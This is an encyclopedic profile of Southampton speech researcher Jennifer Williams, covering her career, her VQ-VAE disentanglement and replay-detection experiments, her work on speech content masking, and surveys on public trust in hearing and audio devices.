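# Jennifer Williams, speech technology researcher at the University of Southampton: career, research and public positions

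## Career from MIT Lincoln Laboratory to Southampton

Jennifer Williams is a computer scientist who works on speech and audio technology. She works at the University of Southampton in England, where she is an assistant professor in Electronics and Computer Science. In her staff profile, the university describes her field as responsible and trustworthy audio processing, particularly privacy, security, deepfake detection and people's rights in their own voices. She started in linguistics, then spent five years building language tools at a US defence research laboratory and completed a doctorate at Edinburgh.

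### Basic terms

A digital recording stores speech as a series of numbers that carries several kinds of information at once. It contains the words, the traces of throat, mouth and pronunciation that let a friend recognise a caller, and the manner of speaking, including pace, mood and sometimes signs of illness. The recording does not mark which numbers carry which kind of information, so a company that collects speech only to transcribe it also holds material that identifies the speakers.

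Speaker verification automatically checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. A bank might use it for telephone calls. The customer records a voice sample when signing up, and on later calls a program compares the caller's voice with that sample and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. An attacker can try to get past the check with an old recording or an audio deepfake, which is synthetic or converted speech made to sound like a particular person. Anti-spoofing methods detect these attacks. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021), an overview for readers outside the speech field, credits much of the progress on anti-spoofing to ASVspoof, an initiative begun in 2015.

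Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that the speaker cannot be recognised while the words stay usable. A second initiative, VoicePrivacy, began in 2020, and entrants to its first challenge had to alter speech so that verification systems could no longer recognise the speaker. The strength of the disguise can therefore be measured by how badly these systems perform on the altered speech. Anonymisation does not provide content privacy, which means hiding what was said. A caller whose voice is perfectly disguised still reveals a home address by reading it out.

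### Linguistics and Lincoln Laboratory

The fullest list of her degrees is in the University of Southampton's *Dr Jennifer Williams*, an archived staff page from 2022. She took a BA in applied linguistics at Portland State University in 2009 and a master's in computational linguistics at Georgetown University in 2012. She then took a research master's in data science in 2018 and her doctorate in 2021, both at Edinburgh.

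Between her degrees at Georgetown and Edinburgh, Williams spent five years on the technical staff of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US Department of Defense. She prototyped text and speech tools there. Her biographies don't date the job, but her degrees leave room for roughly 2012 to 2017, and published work places her there in 2014 and 2016. Two short biographies, OECD's *Jennifer Williams* from late 2024 and OeisWiki's *User:Jennifer Williams* from her student years, shorten the employer to "MIT", but she worked at the laboratory rather than in a teaching department.

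In May 2016, MIT News' *Finding relevant data in a sea of languages* described CLASE, a search engine that Williams's group at Lincoln Laboratory had built for the Federal Bureau of Investigation. With it, an analyst who read only English could search documents in other languages. The software identified each document's language, then translated it into English, keeping several possible translations of each word with a probability for each. An English query could then find a document even when the right translation was only the second or third most likely.

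Williams worked on the first step, language identification, and the last, presenting search results to the analyst. Identifying a language is difficult when people write Arabic, Russian or Chinese in Latin letters, as they often do on social media. "No universal language identification system exists," she told MIT News. A machine translation of a whole document could be long and garbled, so she led work on summaries that favoured whatever the analyst had searched for.

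*Finding Good Enough* (Williams, Tam and Shen, 2014) is the main publication from that work. The FBI sponsored the research. The three researchers took 50 queries and 500 Farsi documents from a public test collection, choosing five relevant and five irrelevant documents for each query. They summarised machine translations of the documents in 13 ways. One was the full translation, and four methods picked out the three highest-scoring sentences. The other eight produced word clouds of a document's twelve highest-scoring words, with higher scores in larger type. Five of these were biased towards the query, mostly by doubling the score of any word that appeared in it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then read a description of what a searcher wanted and one summary, and decided whether the document was relevant. Five workers judged each pairing, earning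 one cent per decision.

Query-biased word clouds did best on five of the seven measures. On average, workers using them found 78 per cent of the relevant documents, against 64 per cent with the full translation, and took about a sixth as long to judge a relevant document. But they were also more inclined to judge documents relevant, and correctly rejected only 49 per cent of the irrelevant ones, against 71 per cent with the full translation. Half the documents were relevant, so overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, and it was slightly higher with the full translation.

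It is less certain how much the query bias itself contributed. Williams and colleagues compared strategies by averaging the methods within each, and one weak method, which ranked words only by rarity, lowered the average for the unbiased clouds. The other two unbiased clouds scored as well as the query-biased average, or slightly better, on the combined measure of precision and recall. The readiness to say yes may not have been a drawback for the sponsor. Michael Coury, a colleague on the project, told MIT News that the team wanted to retrieve every relevant document because a missed one could be key evidence. According to the same article, Williams does not like word clouds.

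All of this concerns text. Her biographies describe the Lincoln job as also covering speech, but speech becomes the centre of her published work only at Edinburgh.

### Edinburgh, Tokyo and a job in industry

Williams's doctorate was in data science, according to her biography in the University of Jaffna's July 2023 programme, *IEEE Summer School On Computational Intelligence*. She studied disentanglement, which means splitting a speech recording's numerical representation into parts that each carry one kind of information, such as the words or the speaker's identity. Midway through the doctorate, Williams (2020) wrote in *End-to-End Signal Factorization for Speech* that she planned to separate several kinds of information at once in her dissertation.

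The work has ties to the university's Centre for Speech Technology Research (CSTR) through her collaborators. She wrote an early paper from it, *Disentangling style factors from speaker representations* (Williams and King, 2019), with Simon King, whom CSTR lists as its director. A co-author in his position would usually be her supervisor, but joint authorship alone does not confirm that he was.

She also worked with Junichi Yamagishi's laboratory at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, which lists her as a doctoral student on its page for *Learning Disentangled Phone and Speaker Representations in a Semi-Supervised VQ-VAE Paradigm* (Williams, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). Her university profile confirms a research period in Tokyo and mentions another in Singapore. Her record includes no date or host institution for the Singapore stay.

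During her doctorate, Williams worked part-time in industry on voice recognition for edge devices, which are small machines such as watches or sensors that run the software themselves instead of sending the sound to a remote server. Her biography from the April 2024 workshop Trustworthy Speech Processing does not name the employer. Her University of Jaffna biography says that in 2023 she was a part-time Senior Speech Scientist at MyVoice AI, a London start-up that verifies people by voice on very low-power devices. The descriptions are similar, so this may be the same job, but no source connects them. In 2023 she was working on commercial speaker verification while leading university projects on voice anonymisation. Her biographies from 2024 onwards no longer list the company.

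### Southampton

Her first post at the University of Southampton was as a postdoctoral research fellow on Citizen-Centric AI Systems, a project on AI that serves the people who live with it. The university said in 2022 that she was looking for ways to use speech and audio in smart energy management, for instance by detecting from sound whether a room is occupied, so that a building doesn't heat empty rooms. Using microphones to detect people raises an obvious privacy problem, and her listed interests already included concealing speaker attributes and spoken content.

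She then moved to a faculty post in the Agents, Interaction and Complexity group. According to the University of Jaffna biography, she joined the group in 2022, but it does not separate the fellowship from the faculty appointment, so the month of the change is unclear. She remains connected to the earlier project, and Citizen-Centric AI Systems' page *Dr Jennifer Williams* now lists her as an academic collaborator.

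In *AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems*, slides for a meeting at the Royal Society in March 2025, Williams (2025) called herself a lecturer. The university's profile still listed her as an assistant professor in July 2026. Both titles refer to the same post. "Lecturer" is the traditional British title for the first level of a permanent academic career, and "assistant professor" is the North American equivalent, which some British universities have adopted. Some hosts and collaborators write "Prof. Jennifer Williams", but this does not mean she holds a full professorship, since people in many countries use "Prof." for any member of faculty.

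Williams did much of her Southampton research through the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub of UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London ran the hub, which coordinated a £33 million research programme on whether and when people can rely on systems that act with some independence. Williams led several of its projects as principal investigator, including ones on trustworthy audio, public trust in voice anonymisation, and assessing pain from speech. The last of these, TAME Pain, received an honourable mention at the hub's 2023 symposium. The projects also had partners abroad, including Shuo Zhang. Tufts University's *New publication on trustworthy AI* (2025) describes Zhang's work with her team on letting people decide how devices capture sound.

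Williams's largest step away from audio was a project funded by the research programme Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). The project was a partnership between Britain, the United States and Australia on regulating AI in safety-critical systems, those whose failure can cause serious harm, as in aviation or shipping. Williams was principal investigator, with Peng Wei in the United States and Zena Assaad in Australia as co-investigators, and the project was scheduled to run from March 2024 to late 2025. In the abstract of her talk at Trustworthy Speech Processing in April 2024, she wrote that speech researchers now had to consider how AI regulation and safety affected their technical work, and that these also opened new lines of research.

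### Roles outside the university

Williams's longest-running outside commitment is to the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA), the field's main scientific society. By 2022 she was helping to organise events for its special interest group on security and privacy in speech communication, and in July 2023 she was serving a two-year term as the group's chair. The group tries to bring engineers together with lawyers, cryptographers and cognitive scientists.

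Williams is a former chair of ISCA's Security and Privacy in Speech Communication group. The group's page lists Ingo Siegert as chair in the team elected for 2025 to 2027 and Williams as a member of the advisory board. She had already described herself as "Former Chair" in slides from March 2025. Her University of Southampton profile still listed her as chair in July 2026, but it is out of date. She probably handed over around the end of 2024, since her OECD biography still listed her as chair late that year.

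She has also sat on ISCA's committee for postdoctoral and early-career researchers, and was senior chair for the special sessions at Interspeech 2023, the association's annual conference. ISCA (2026) published an October message to members signed "Jennifer Williams, ISCA Secretary-General". The page gives no affiliation and the name is common, but her years of service in the association make it very likely that this is the same person. If so, it is the most senior professional office in her record. The association has more than 2,100 members in 68 countries. According to ISCA's *Portfolio of Board Members*, the secretary-general works with the president to prepare the agendas for board meetings and the general assembly, takes the minutes and schedules elections.

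By late 2024 Williams was also an associate scientific advisor to BridgeAI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, where she advised small and medium-sized firms in the creative industries. Her March 2025 slides describe this role as a secondment from Southampton, and the university still listed it in July 2026. By April 2024 she was a co-investigator at the National Edge AI Hub, a UK consortium of 12 universities working on AI that runs on local devices, and its engagement director for the south of England. She was still engagement director in March 2025.

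Williams also has a role on a speaker recognition subcommittee, part of the forensic science committees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The subcommittee deals with how an examiner should judge whether the voice on a recording is a suspect's. The April 2024 biography at Trustworthy Speech Processing describes Williams as an "affiliate member" who helps to develop US and international standards, while the Southampton profile uses only "member". The first description is more specific and probably more accurate.

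## Doctoral experiments on separating voice, words and style

In her doctoral research, Williams investigated whether the kinds of information mixed in speech can be separated and changed one at a time. Her 2020 dissertation plan proposed a single system that would split a recording into three representations, one each for the speaker, the words, and the style and emotion of the delivery. Software could then recombine them, changing the speaker but keeping the words and style for voice conversion, or keeping the speaker and changing the rest for speech synthesis. Other researchers had separated individual factors, but Williams wrote that no existing method learned several in one system.

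Speech researchers had long isolated speaker information by removing everything else, which they usually discarded. Disentanglement, as Williams used the word, keeps every part in a form that other programs can use. She expected purer speaker representations to make voice identification more secure, and she described separating words from voice as the core of voice privacy technology.

### Style inside speaker summaries

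Her early experiments started from summaries of recordings that speaker verification systems already produced. These systems reduce each recording to a fixed-length list of numbers so that they can compare recordings of different lengths. The two common kinds of list were i-vectors and x-vectors.

An i-vector comes from a statistical model that describes the sounds of speech as a large set of overlapping clusters. Each recording shifts the centres of those clusters, and the model expresses the shift as M = m + Tw. M is the long list of cluster centres for the recording, m is the same list for speech in general, and T is a matrix, learned from many recordings, of the main ways recordings differ. The i-vector is the model's estimate of w, a much shorter list.

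An x-vector comes from a neural network trained to identify the speaker. Its early layers process slices of sound a few hundredths of a second long. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of their outputs across the whole recording, so the result is the same size however long the person talked. The next layer turns these statistics into the x-vector.

Williams and King showed that both kinds of summary held information about speaking style in one data set and emotion in another, as well as the speaker's identity, even after compression to fewer dimensions. To separate speaker identity from style or emotion, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a smaller code and then rebuilds the input from that code. They divided the code into two parts and trained extra classifiers alongside the autoencoder, each with only one part as input. This pushed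 speaker information towards one part and style or emotion towards the other. They checked the result by trying to classify style and emotion from each part separately. Speaker recognition normally ignores this variation as interference from the recording channel, but Williams and King concluded that it may contain usable information about style.

*Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019), from Johns Hopkins University, cited the result on style and emotion and used simple classifiers to test for other properties. From the largest summaries, a classifier identified the correct recording session out of more than 800 about 45 per cent of the time. Classifiers could also identify which of ten common phrases a person had spoken, with a combined precision and recall score of 0.81 for x-vectors and 0.70 for i-vectors. A company that stores only these speaker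 summaries is therefore also storing some information about what people said.

### Detecting replayed speech

Traces of the recording conditions interfere with speaker verification but help with anti-spoofing. A replayed recording contains the real customer's voice, so a detector has to rely on signs of the loudspeaker and the room.

In *Speech Replay Detection with x-Vector Attack Embeddings and Spectral Features*, Williams and Rownicka (2019) described their entry to the replay task of that year's ASVspoof challenge. They trained an x-vector network to recognise recording conditions instead of speakers. The challenge data simulated 27 acoustic environments, which differed in room size, reverberation and the talker's distance from the microphone. It also included nine kinds of attack, which differed in the attacker's distance from the talker and the quality of the replay device. Counting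 genuine speech as a tenth category gave 270 combinations, and the network identified the right one about 85 per cent of the time on held-out training data. They then reduced each x-vector to ten numbers, combined these with 400 measurements of energy in different frequency bands, and trained a second network to score each recording from −1 (spoofed) to +1 (genuine).

On the challenge's evaluation data, their system had an equal error rate of 9.15 per cent, against 11.0 and 13.5 per cent for the organisers' two baselines. This is the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. The lead was narrower on the main measure, which combines the detector's errors with those of a verification system. Their system scored 0.235 on it, against 0.245 for the better baseline.

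The x-vectors contributed only part of this. Alone, they detected replays poorly, with an error rate of 31.9 per cent on the development data. The frequency measurements alone had an error rate of 8.5 per cent, and combining the two lowered it to 7.7 per cent. The small amount of random noise that Williams and Rownicka added during training mattered more, since without it the combined system's error rose to 9.2 per cent. Replays through good equipment remained hard to detect because a near-perfect loudspeaker leaves few traces.

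### Turning speech into codes

An x-vector averages over a whole recording, so it loses the order of the sounds. Williams turned to the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues had published in 2017, to represent speech in a form that a program could edit and play back.

The process has three steps. An encoder turns audio into a series of vectors, in Williams's version 250 of them for each second of sound. The system then compares each vector z with a codebook, a learned list of reference vectors e_1, e_2 and so on, and replaces it with the nearest entry:

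k = argmin_j ||z − e_j||

The number k is the code for that instant, so the recording becomes a string of whole numbers. A decoder then looks up the codebook vectors and generates a waveform from them. Each code covers four milliseconds, much shorter than a phone (a single speech sound such as a vowel or consonant).

Williams and colleagues gave the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

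L = L_R + αL_VQ + βL_C

The reconstruction term, L_R = −log p(x | z_q(x)), is large when the decoder assigns a low probability to the original audio x given the quantised vectors z_q(x). The codebook term, L_VQ = ||sg[z_e(x)] − e||², pulls the chosen codebook entry e towards the encoder's output z_e(x). The commitment term, L_C = ||z_e(x) − sg[e]||², pulls the encoder's output towards the entry. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", holds its argument fixed, so each of these two terms changes only one of the two vectors. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

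### A separate codebook for the speaker

In the original design, the codebook handled only the sounds, and the decoder received the speaker's identity as a position in a fixed list, so it had no good way to represent a person missing from the list. Williams and colleagues added a second encoder with its own codebook of 256 entries. This encoder averages over time to produce one code for the whole recording, while the original encoder still produces the string of phone codes. They also added matching codebook and commitment terms to the loss for the speaker encoder.

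They trained the system on 100 English speakers and tested it with familiar and new speakers and texts. The simplest version was trained without speaker labels. Another added a classifier that trained the speaker encoder to identify the speakers. The last also attached a speaker classifier to the phone encoder and trained that encoder to make the classifier fail, which should remove traces of the voice from the phone codes. They measured intelligibility with a commercial speech recogniser and compared x-vectors to see how closely the rebuilt voice matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match.

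| System | Word error, average | Word error, new speakers and texts | Voice similarity, average | Phone error from codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 9.0% | 8.2% | – | 30.6% |
| Original VQ-VAE | 65.6% | 87.9% | 0.66 | 40.9% |
| Speaker codebook, no labels | 82.1% | 74.5% | 0.50 | 42.1% |
| Speaker codebook with labels | 31.1% | 30.8% | 0.89 | 43.4% |
| Labels and adversarial training | 27.6% | 26.8% | 0.89 | 43.1% |

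The gains were large but depended on the speaker labels. Without them, the system gave every speaker the same code, a failure known as codebook collapse. Much of the improvement also came from speakers the original model could not represent. For familiar speakers, the original model matched the voice slightly better, at 0.94 against 0.89. The last column of the table shows the error rate of a separate recogniser identifying speech sounds from the phone codes or, for natural speech, from ordinary audio features. By that measure, adding the speaker codebook made the phone codes slightly worse.

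Williams and colleagues also used the speaker codes to work out who was talking when in recordings of two people. The best version had an average error of 31.9 per cent, against 35.8 per cent for an x-vector baseline. The baseline did better on texts that had appeared in training and much worse on texts that had not. Its developers had tuned it on a different collection of recordings, which put it at a disadvantage.

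### Four small tests

Until then, researchers had mostly judged disentanglement by whether a classifier lost accuracy after the separation. Williams and King had used classifiers too. In a follow-up paper, *Exploring Disentanglement with Multilingual and Monolingual VQ-VAE*, Williams, Fong and colleagues (2021) instead tried to use the separated codes for practical tasks. They compared the English model with a version they had retrained on English, French, German and Italian. The multilingual recordings came from 36 people who each spoke two or three of the languages. Seven groups of 20 paid listeners judged the results, but none judged Italian.

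The simplest task was to encode a recording and rebuild it unchanged. On a scale from 1 to 5, listeners gave the English model's output 3.3 for naturalness, against 4.0 for the real recordings. The multilingual model's output scored 2.9 in French, against 3.4 for the real recordings, but only 1.6 in English, against 4.1. The test used six examples per language, and the researchers cautioned that the scores might not generalise.

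For voice transformation, they kept the phone codes and swapped the speaker code. Naturalness scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.4. They also made new voices by averaging two speaker vectors, and these sounded about as natural as the rest. But the multilingual model had learned only 11 speaker codes for its 36 people, and the English model only 18 for about 110, so several people shared a code. Each code represented a type of voice more than a particular person. This is a defect in a system meant to reproduce a particular speaker's voice, though it might suit a system meant to disguise it.

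The third task joined phone codes from the same person speaking two languages. If the phone codes held no trace of the voice, the speaker should have sounded the same throughout. Listeners heard the same speaker in 61 to 78 per cent of their judgements, depending on the languages. When they compared the result with spliced real recordings, 75 per cent heard the same speaker for German followed by English, but only 31 per cent did for French followed by English. Williams and colleagues suggested that the uneven amounts of training data in each language might be responsible. They could not measure intelligibility because too many listeners ignored the instructions, with some writing down the names of the languages instead of the words.

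The last task was masking, which hides chosen words while keeping the speaker's voice. In an invented example, a caller says "please ring Maria at noon", and the system produces one speaker code, 41, and the phone codes in this table. A real name would take up about a hundred codes.

| Illustrative phone codes | "please ring" | "Maria" | "at noon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 87 87 305 | 301 44 9 209 | 56 56 310 18 |
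| Masked with noise codes | 12 87 87 305 | 402 17 17 388 | 56 56 310 18 |
| Masked by reversal | 12 87 87 305 | 209 9 44 301 | 56 56 310 18 |

The speaker code stays at 41, so the decoder should replace the name with a mumble in the caller's own voice. The noise codes come from an artificial sound with the rhythm and frequency range of speech but no words. They overwrite the name permanently, whereas anyone can recover a reversed name by playing the audio backwards.

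Williams and colleagues tested both masks on two sentences, each read by a woman and a man, making 16 examples in total. In 64 to 78 per cent of answers, listeners said the voice stayed consistent. The other answers suggest that changing the phone codes also changed the voice somewhat, so the separation was incomplete. Without a score for unmasked speech, though, it is hard to say how much of this the masking caused.

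The evidence on intelligibility is weaker. The speech recogniser's error rate was 24 per cent on the natural recordings and between 47 and 68 per cent on the masked ones. Some increase is inevitable because the mask removes words on purpose, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rest came from damage to neighbouring words. Masking "raindrops in the air" removes four words from a sixteen-word sentence, which would add about 25 points to the error rate. The rate rose by 37 to 44 points when phrases in that later position were masked, so the process probably did damage other words. Testing the same sentences rebuilt without a mask would have helped separate the two effects. The study also did not measure how often a listener could still make out the hidden phrase.

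Williams and colleagues called the masking exercise a "toy problem". They had chosen the phrases themselves and already knew when each one began and ended. A working product would first have to find the sensitive words, and on a live call it would have to find them almost instantly.

### The case for content privacy

A companion paper, *Revisiting Speech Content Privacy* (Williams, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2021), argued that hiding the words deserved attention of its own. Privacy research in speech had concentrated on hiding the speaker, and the paper described older methods of hiding the words as too blunt. Masking noise played in an office covers the entire conversation. A broadcaster's bleep hides one phrase, but it interrupts the listener and removes the speaker's voice along with the words.

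The paper described several situations that call for something more selective. A voice assistant may record a private conversation by accident, and a phone could mask the sensitive parts before storing the recording. A court may need to release testimony without revealing everything the witness said. Screen readers read blind people's private messages aloud where others can hear. Earbuds keep the messages private but block traffic noise and other sounds that blind people rely on. Masking inside the screen reader would hide the message from the user too, so the paper suggested a specially designed earbud instead.

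These cases need different kinds of mask. Someone sending a message over an insecure line needs a recoverable mask, which the recipient can undo. A hospital or company sharing a speech database with outsiders needs a non-recoverable one, because a reversible mask leaves the secret in the file. Adding noise on top of a phrase can fall between the two. In one example, Williams and colleagues used a noise-removal technique to try to recover a masked phrase, and more of the speech came back when they had added noise to the phrase than when they had replaced it with noise.

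There was no agreed way to evaluate any of this. The paper proposed a mask error rate:

MER = (αFN + βFP) / (TN + TP + FN + FP)

FN counts sensitive words left audible, and FP counts harmless words masked. TN and TP count the words handled correctly, so the denominator is the total number of words. The weights α and β reflect that leaving a sensitive word audible usually does more harm than masking a harmless one. With α = 5 and β = 1, a ten-word sentence with one error of each kind scores 0.6.

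The formula needs precise timings for every word, and it does not cover everything a user cares about. Masking can change the voice enough for speaker verification to reject the real customer, or blur the words on either side. Each problem needs its own test, and a system may do well on one and badly on the other. None of the proposed measures accounts for guessing. In "I'm taking my insulin for my ___", a listener can guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence, so even a perfect mask protects very little.

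### What came of the plan

The two VQ-VAE papers separated who was speaking from what they said. Neither had a codebook for style, the third part of the 2020 plan, and both left further factors to future work. They also recommended better ways to choose codebook size, because their models left much of the available space unused.

Researchers are still working on the same difficulties. *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings*, from 2025, reports that emotional speech makes speaker summaries less accurate and so makes it harder to sort recordings by speaker. Williams and King had found emotion in i-vectors and x-vectors six years earlier. The paper proposes another disentangling autoencoder as a remedy. In a doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London the same year, Luo found that standard autoencoders of this type, for speech and music, were still prone to collapse and sensitive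 to their settings. In *Learning Disentangled Speech Representations* (2023, revised 2025), Brima, Krumnack and colleagues point to a shortage of labelled speech for checking whether a separation has worked. Separation also matters for voice anonymisation, because if a system disguises people by swapping the speaker code, any trace of identity left in the phone codes will survive in the disguised recording.

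## Surveys and studies of public trust in audio technology

In her doctoral experiments, Williams studied what software can separate or hide in a recording. At Southampton, she also began studying what people expect of the devices that record them.

### The trustworthy audio project

The TAS Hub's trustworthy audio project, led by Southampton in partnership with Nottingham, ran for a year from August 2022. According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Co-Design of Context-Aware Trustworthy Audio Capture*, the team studied how people experience trust in "autonomous audio systems" in different contexts. The term covers anything that captures speech or sound, including home assistants, smart watches and cars with microphones. The team planned a listening survey in which participants would choose how to modify audio in imagined scenarios.

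Scenarios suit this subject because someone may welcome a microphone in a hearing aid but object to the same microphone in an office ceiling. They also let researchers ask about products that nobody sells yet. Their weakness is that people may react differently to a real device.

### The 2023 pilot survey

In *Socio-Technical Trust for Multi-Modal Hearing Assistive Technology* (2023), Williams, Azim and colleagues reported a first trial with 45 people in the UK, balanced between men and women. They recruited paid participants through Prolific and ran the questionnaire online in Qualtrics. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the researchers merged the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers. This table shortens the statements about rights.

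| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I reveal personal information when I speak | 70.45% | 15.91% | 13.64% |
| My identity includes my voice | 93.18% | 4.55% | 2.27% |
| Nobody needs my permission to record me | 18.19% | 18.18% | 63.63% |
| I read privacy policies carefully before agreeing | 34.09% | 4.55% | 61.36% |
| Audio technology has harmed me | 0.00% | 9.09% | 90.91% |
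| I don't know whether anyone has used my voice | 75.00% | 15.91% | 9.09% |
| I want to know about any use of my voice, and its purpose | 95.45% | 4.55% | 0.00% |

The percentages fit 44 answers, not 45, since 95.45 per cent, for example, is 42 out of 44. Almost everyone wanted to know how their voice is used, but 27 people said they did not read privacy policies carefully, which is where companies usually disclose this.

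The statement about permission is ambiguous. The 28 people who rejected it may have been describing what they thought the law is or what it should be. Nobody reported being harmed, so bad experiences probably don't explain the concern. However, people who can't tell whether someone has used their voice may not know about every harm.

### Hearing aids and other people's conversations

One scenario concerned Jane, who is almost completely deaf. Her hearing aid can enhance particular voices within 5 to 10 metres and produce transcripts that she can read later on her phone.

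| Statement about Jane | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid should enhance my voice only if I am speaking with her | 72.72% | 13.64% | 13.63% |
| She might overhear a conversation not meant for her | 90.91% | 0.00% | 9.09% |
| I have a right to know if an AI device is amplifying my voice | 63.63% | 13.64% | 22.72% |
| I am not comfortable with transcription without my permission | 45.45% | 13.64% | 40.91% |
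| She has a right to the device whatever I think about my privacy | 65.91% | 18.18% | 15.91% |
| I worry that the transcript will get my words wrong | 65.91% | 11.36% | 22.73% |

Of the 44 respondents, 40 thought Jane might overhear something private and 29 upheld her right to the device. At least 25 people, more than half the sample, must therefore have seen a risk to privacy and still put Jane's right to use the device first.

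Thirty-two people also said the aid should enhance their voice only when they were talking to Jane, so the device has to detect whom she is listening to. Williams and colleagues mentioned research on hearing aids that follow the wearer's gaze. Tracking gaze could help, but it adds visual sensing to a device that already picks up other people's speech.

Respondents were almost evenly split on transcription, as 20 said it made them uncomfortable and 18 said it did not. More people worried about mistakes in the transcript than about the lack of permission. However, the statement about permission contains two negatives, so some respondents may have misread it.

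Of the 44 answers, 65.91 per cent upheld Jane's right. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so true support could be anywhere from just over half to about four-fifths. That range assumes a random sample of the public, but people who sign up for paid online surveys are not a random sample.

The other published scenario concerned Nancy, a blind woman whose device describes her surroundings aloud. Support for her was higher, with 86.36 per cent saying she had a right to use it in public and private spaces, but 63.63 per cent said they had a right to know that an AI device was observing and describing them. Only 27.27 per cent worried about a database storing too much information about them, and 29.54 per cent wanted control over whether the device described them aloud. Half thought Nancy should wear earphones, which Williams had warned in 2021 can block out the sound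 of traffic.

Only the statement about Jane included an instruction for respondents to set aside their own views on privacy, so the higher support for Nancy doesn't show that people prefer her device to Jane's.

### Why trust matters for hearing technology

Williams and colleagues used the pilot to argue that engineers should consider trust when designing hearing devices, because hearing aids can't help people who won't wear them. They cited a study in which most adults aged 55 to 74 refused to wear theirs. The reasons in the research they reviewed included poor sound, battery trouble, difficult fittings and a belief that the aids helped little in everyday life. Stigma also discourages people, and ordinary earbuds with a listening mode may reduce it because they don't look like medical devices.

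Their seven challenges were social acceptance, combining technologies from different makers, cost and battery life, refusal to wear the device, differences between users, explaining what the AI does, and privacy and security. Solving some of these can make others worse. For example, a device that combines sound, vision and touch may separate voices better, but it costs more, drains its battery faster and collects more data about people nearby.

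Williams and colleagues found no specific guidelines on the privacy of people near a hearing-aid user. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires whoever collects personal data to tell people what they are collecting and why, but a hearing aid can capture someone who is just walking past. The researchers borrowed recommendations for smart glasses, under which makers should collect only the data they need, assess the risks in advance, build in protection by default and let people have their data removed. Makers should also find "new and creative ways" to inform non-users and ask for their consent.

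The team published the full study, *Public perceptions of speech technology trust in the United Kingdom*, in *Computer Speech & Language* in September 2025. Tufts University described it as an extended version of the 2023 paper. The announcement gives no sample size or results, so it doesn't show whether the pilot's pattern held among more people.

*Convenience vs. Control* (2026), a newer study of young voice assistant users, found similar worries about stored recordings. One participant asked how anyone could know that a device was not still recording when nobody had switched it on. Some had refused microphone access or uninstalled the assistant. The researchers also noted complaints that privacy settings were hard to find, which hinders anyone who wants the control that the pilot's respondents asked for.

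### Bystanders, patients and the dead

Williams discussed consent in Sean Riley's *AI & Audio*, an episode of the TAS Hub's podcast recorded on 6 September 2023. She argued that a homeowner who agrees to a voice assistant has not agreed on behalf of visitors. She left open whether the homeowner must therefore warn a friend about the device. Riley pointed out that venues put up signs when someone is filming, and Williams replied that individuals don't seem to have the same obligation.

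A general duty to warn would be burdensome. Nearly everyone carries a microphone, so warnings would be constant, and people might ignore them as they ignore privacy policies. Williams mentioned evidence that people speak differently when they know a device is recording or transcribing them, so a warning can disturb the conversation it is meant to protect. Limiting what a device stores would avoid these problems, but visitors would have to trust a manufacturer they did not choose.

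The same problem arises at work, where employees may find it difficult to refuse microphones even though an employer can easily put up a notice about them. Williams described offices where microphones could unlock doors, take notes or analyse whether everyone in a meeting gets to speak. The UK Acoustics Network lists a talk by her on what would have to change before people felt safe with microphones throughout buildings and cities.

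A duty to warn is harder to justify for medical devices. Williams told Riley that early survey results showed people were less apprehensive about being recorded when they knew that the device was medical. The two scenarios in the 2023 paper can't test this, because both involve a disabled user and there is no comparison with someone using the same device for convenience. If she is right, users could gain acceptance by explaining why they have the device, but they would have to reveal a medical condition to strangers, which Williams raised as a privacy problem itself.

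However, bystanders can't object to a recording they don't know about, and a transcript lasts longer than an overheard remark. Almost two-thirds of the pilot's respondents said they had a right to know even when the device was assistive. A standard light or sound could show that a device is recording without revealing why. This would protect patients only if ordinary recording devices used the same signal, since otherwise it would identify them as patients.

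Williams was more doubtful about recreating the voices of the dead, and she contrasted two actors. Val Kilmer was alive when he lost his ability to speak. CCAIS's *Understanding and Developing Trustworthy Audio* (2023), a page on a related project by Williams and Sebastian Stein, says the start-up Sonantic built a synthetic voice for him. Paul Walker died before one of his *Fast and Furious* films was finished. Williams said the film-makers reconstructed his voice from earlier films and a relative's voice, with the family's consent, but that nobody would ever know whether Walker would have agreed.

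Requiring a person's own consent would rule out almost everyone who died before the technology existed, including people who might have been glad to help their families or see their work completed. In those cases, a family's permission may be the best available evidence of what the person would have wanted. But relatives may also gain money or comfort from the decision, and their wishes may differ from the dead person's. Williams suggested that artists, actors and ordinary people should think now about what happens to their voice data after death. She also said that grieving relatives might one day want to converse with a reconstructed voice, and cautioned that being able to build such a system is no reason to build it.

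### When is a voice anonymous?

A bystander might worry less about a recording that disguised their voice, but machines and human listeners can disagree about whether a disguise is good enough. According to the University of Southampton's *TAS Hub* page on Williams's voice anonymisation project, the right test depends on the attacker. The machine's score matters if a criminal wants to get past a bank's speaker verification, while human perception matters more if a colleague might recognise the voice through a wall.

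Software and human listeners can judge a speaker's identity differently because they rely on different evidence. A verification system compares numerical summaries of voices, while a friend may notice a favourite phrase or an odd rhythm. A disguised voice could therefore fool the software but not the friend, or sound like a stranger yet keep enough of the original for the software to match. According to the project page, the "ground truth" is also unclear, meaning that researchers have no agreed correct answer for checking either judgement.

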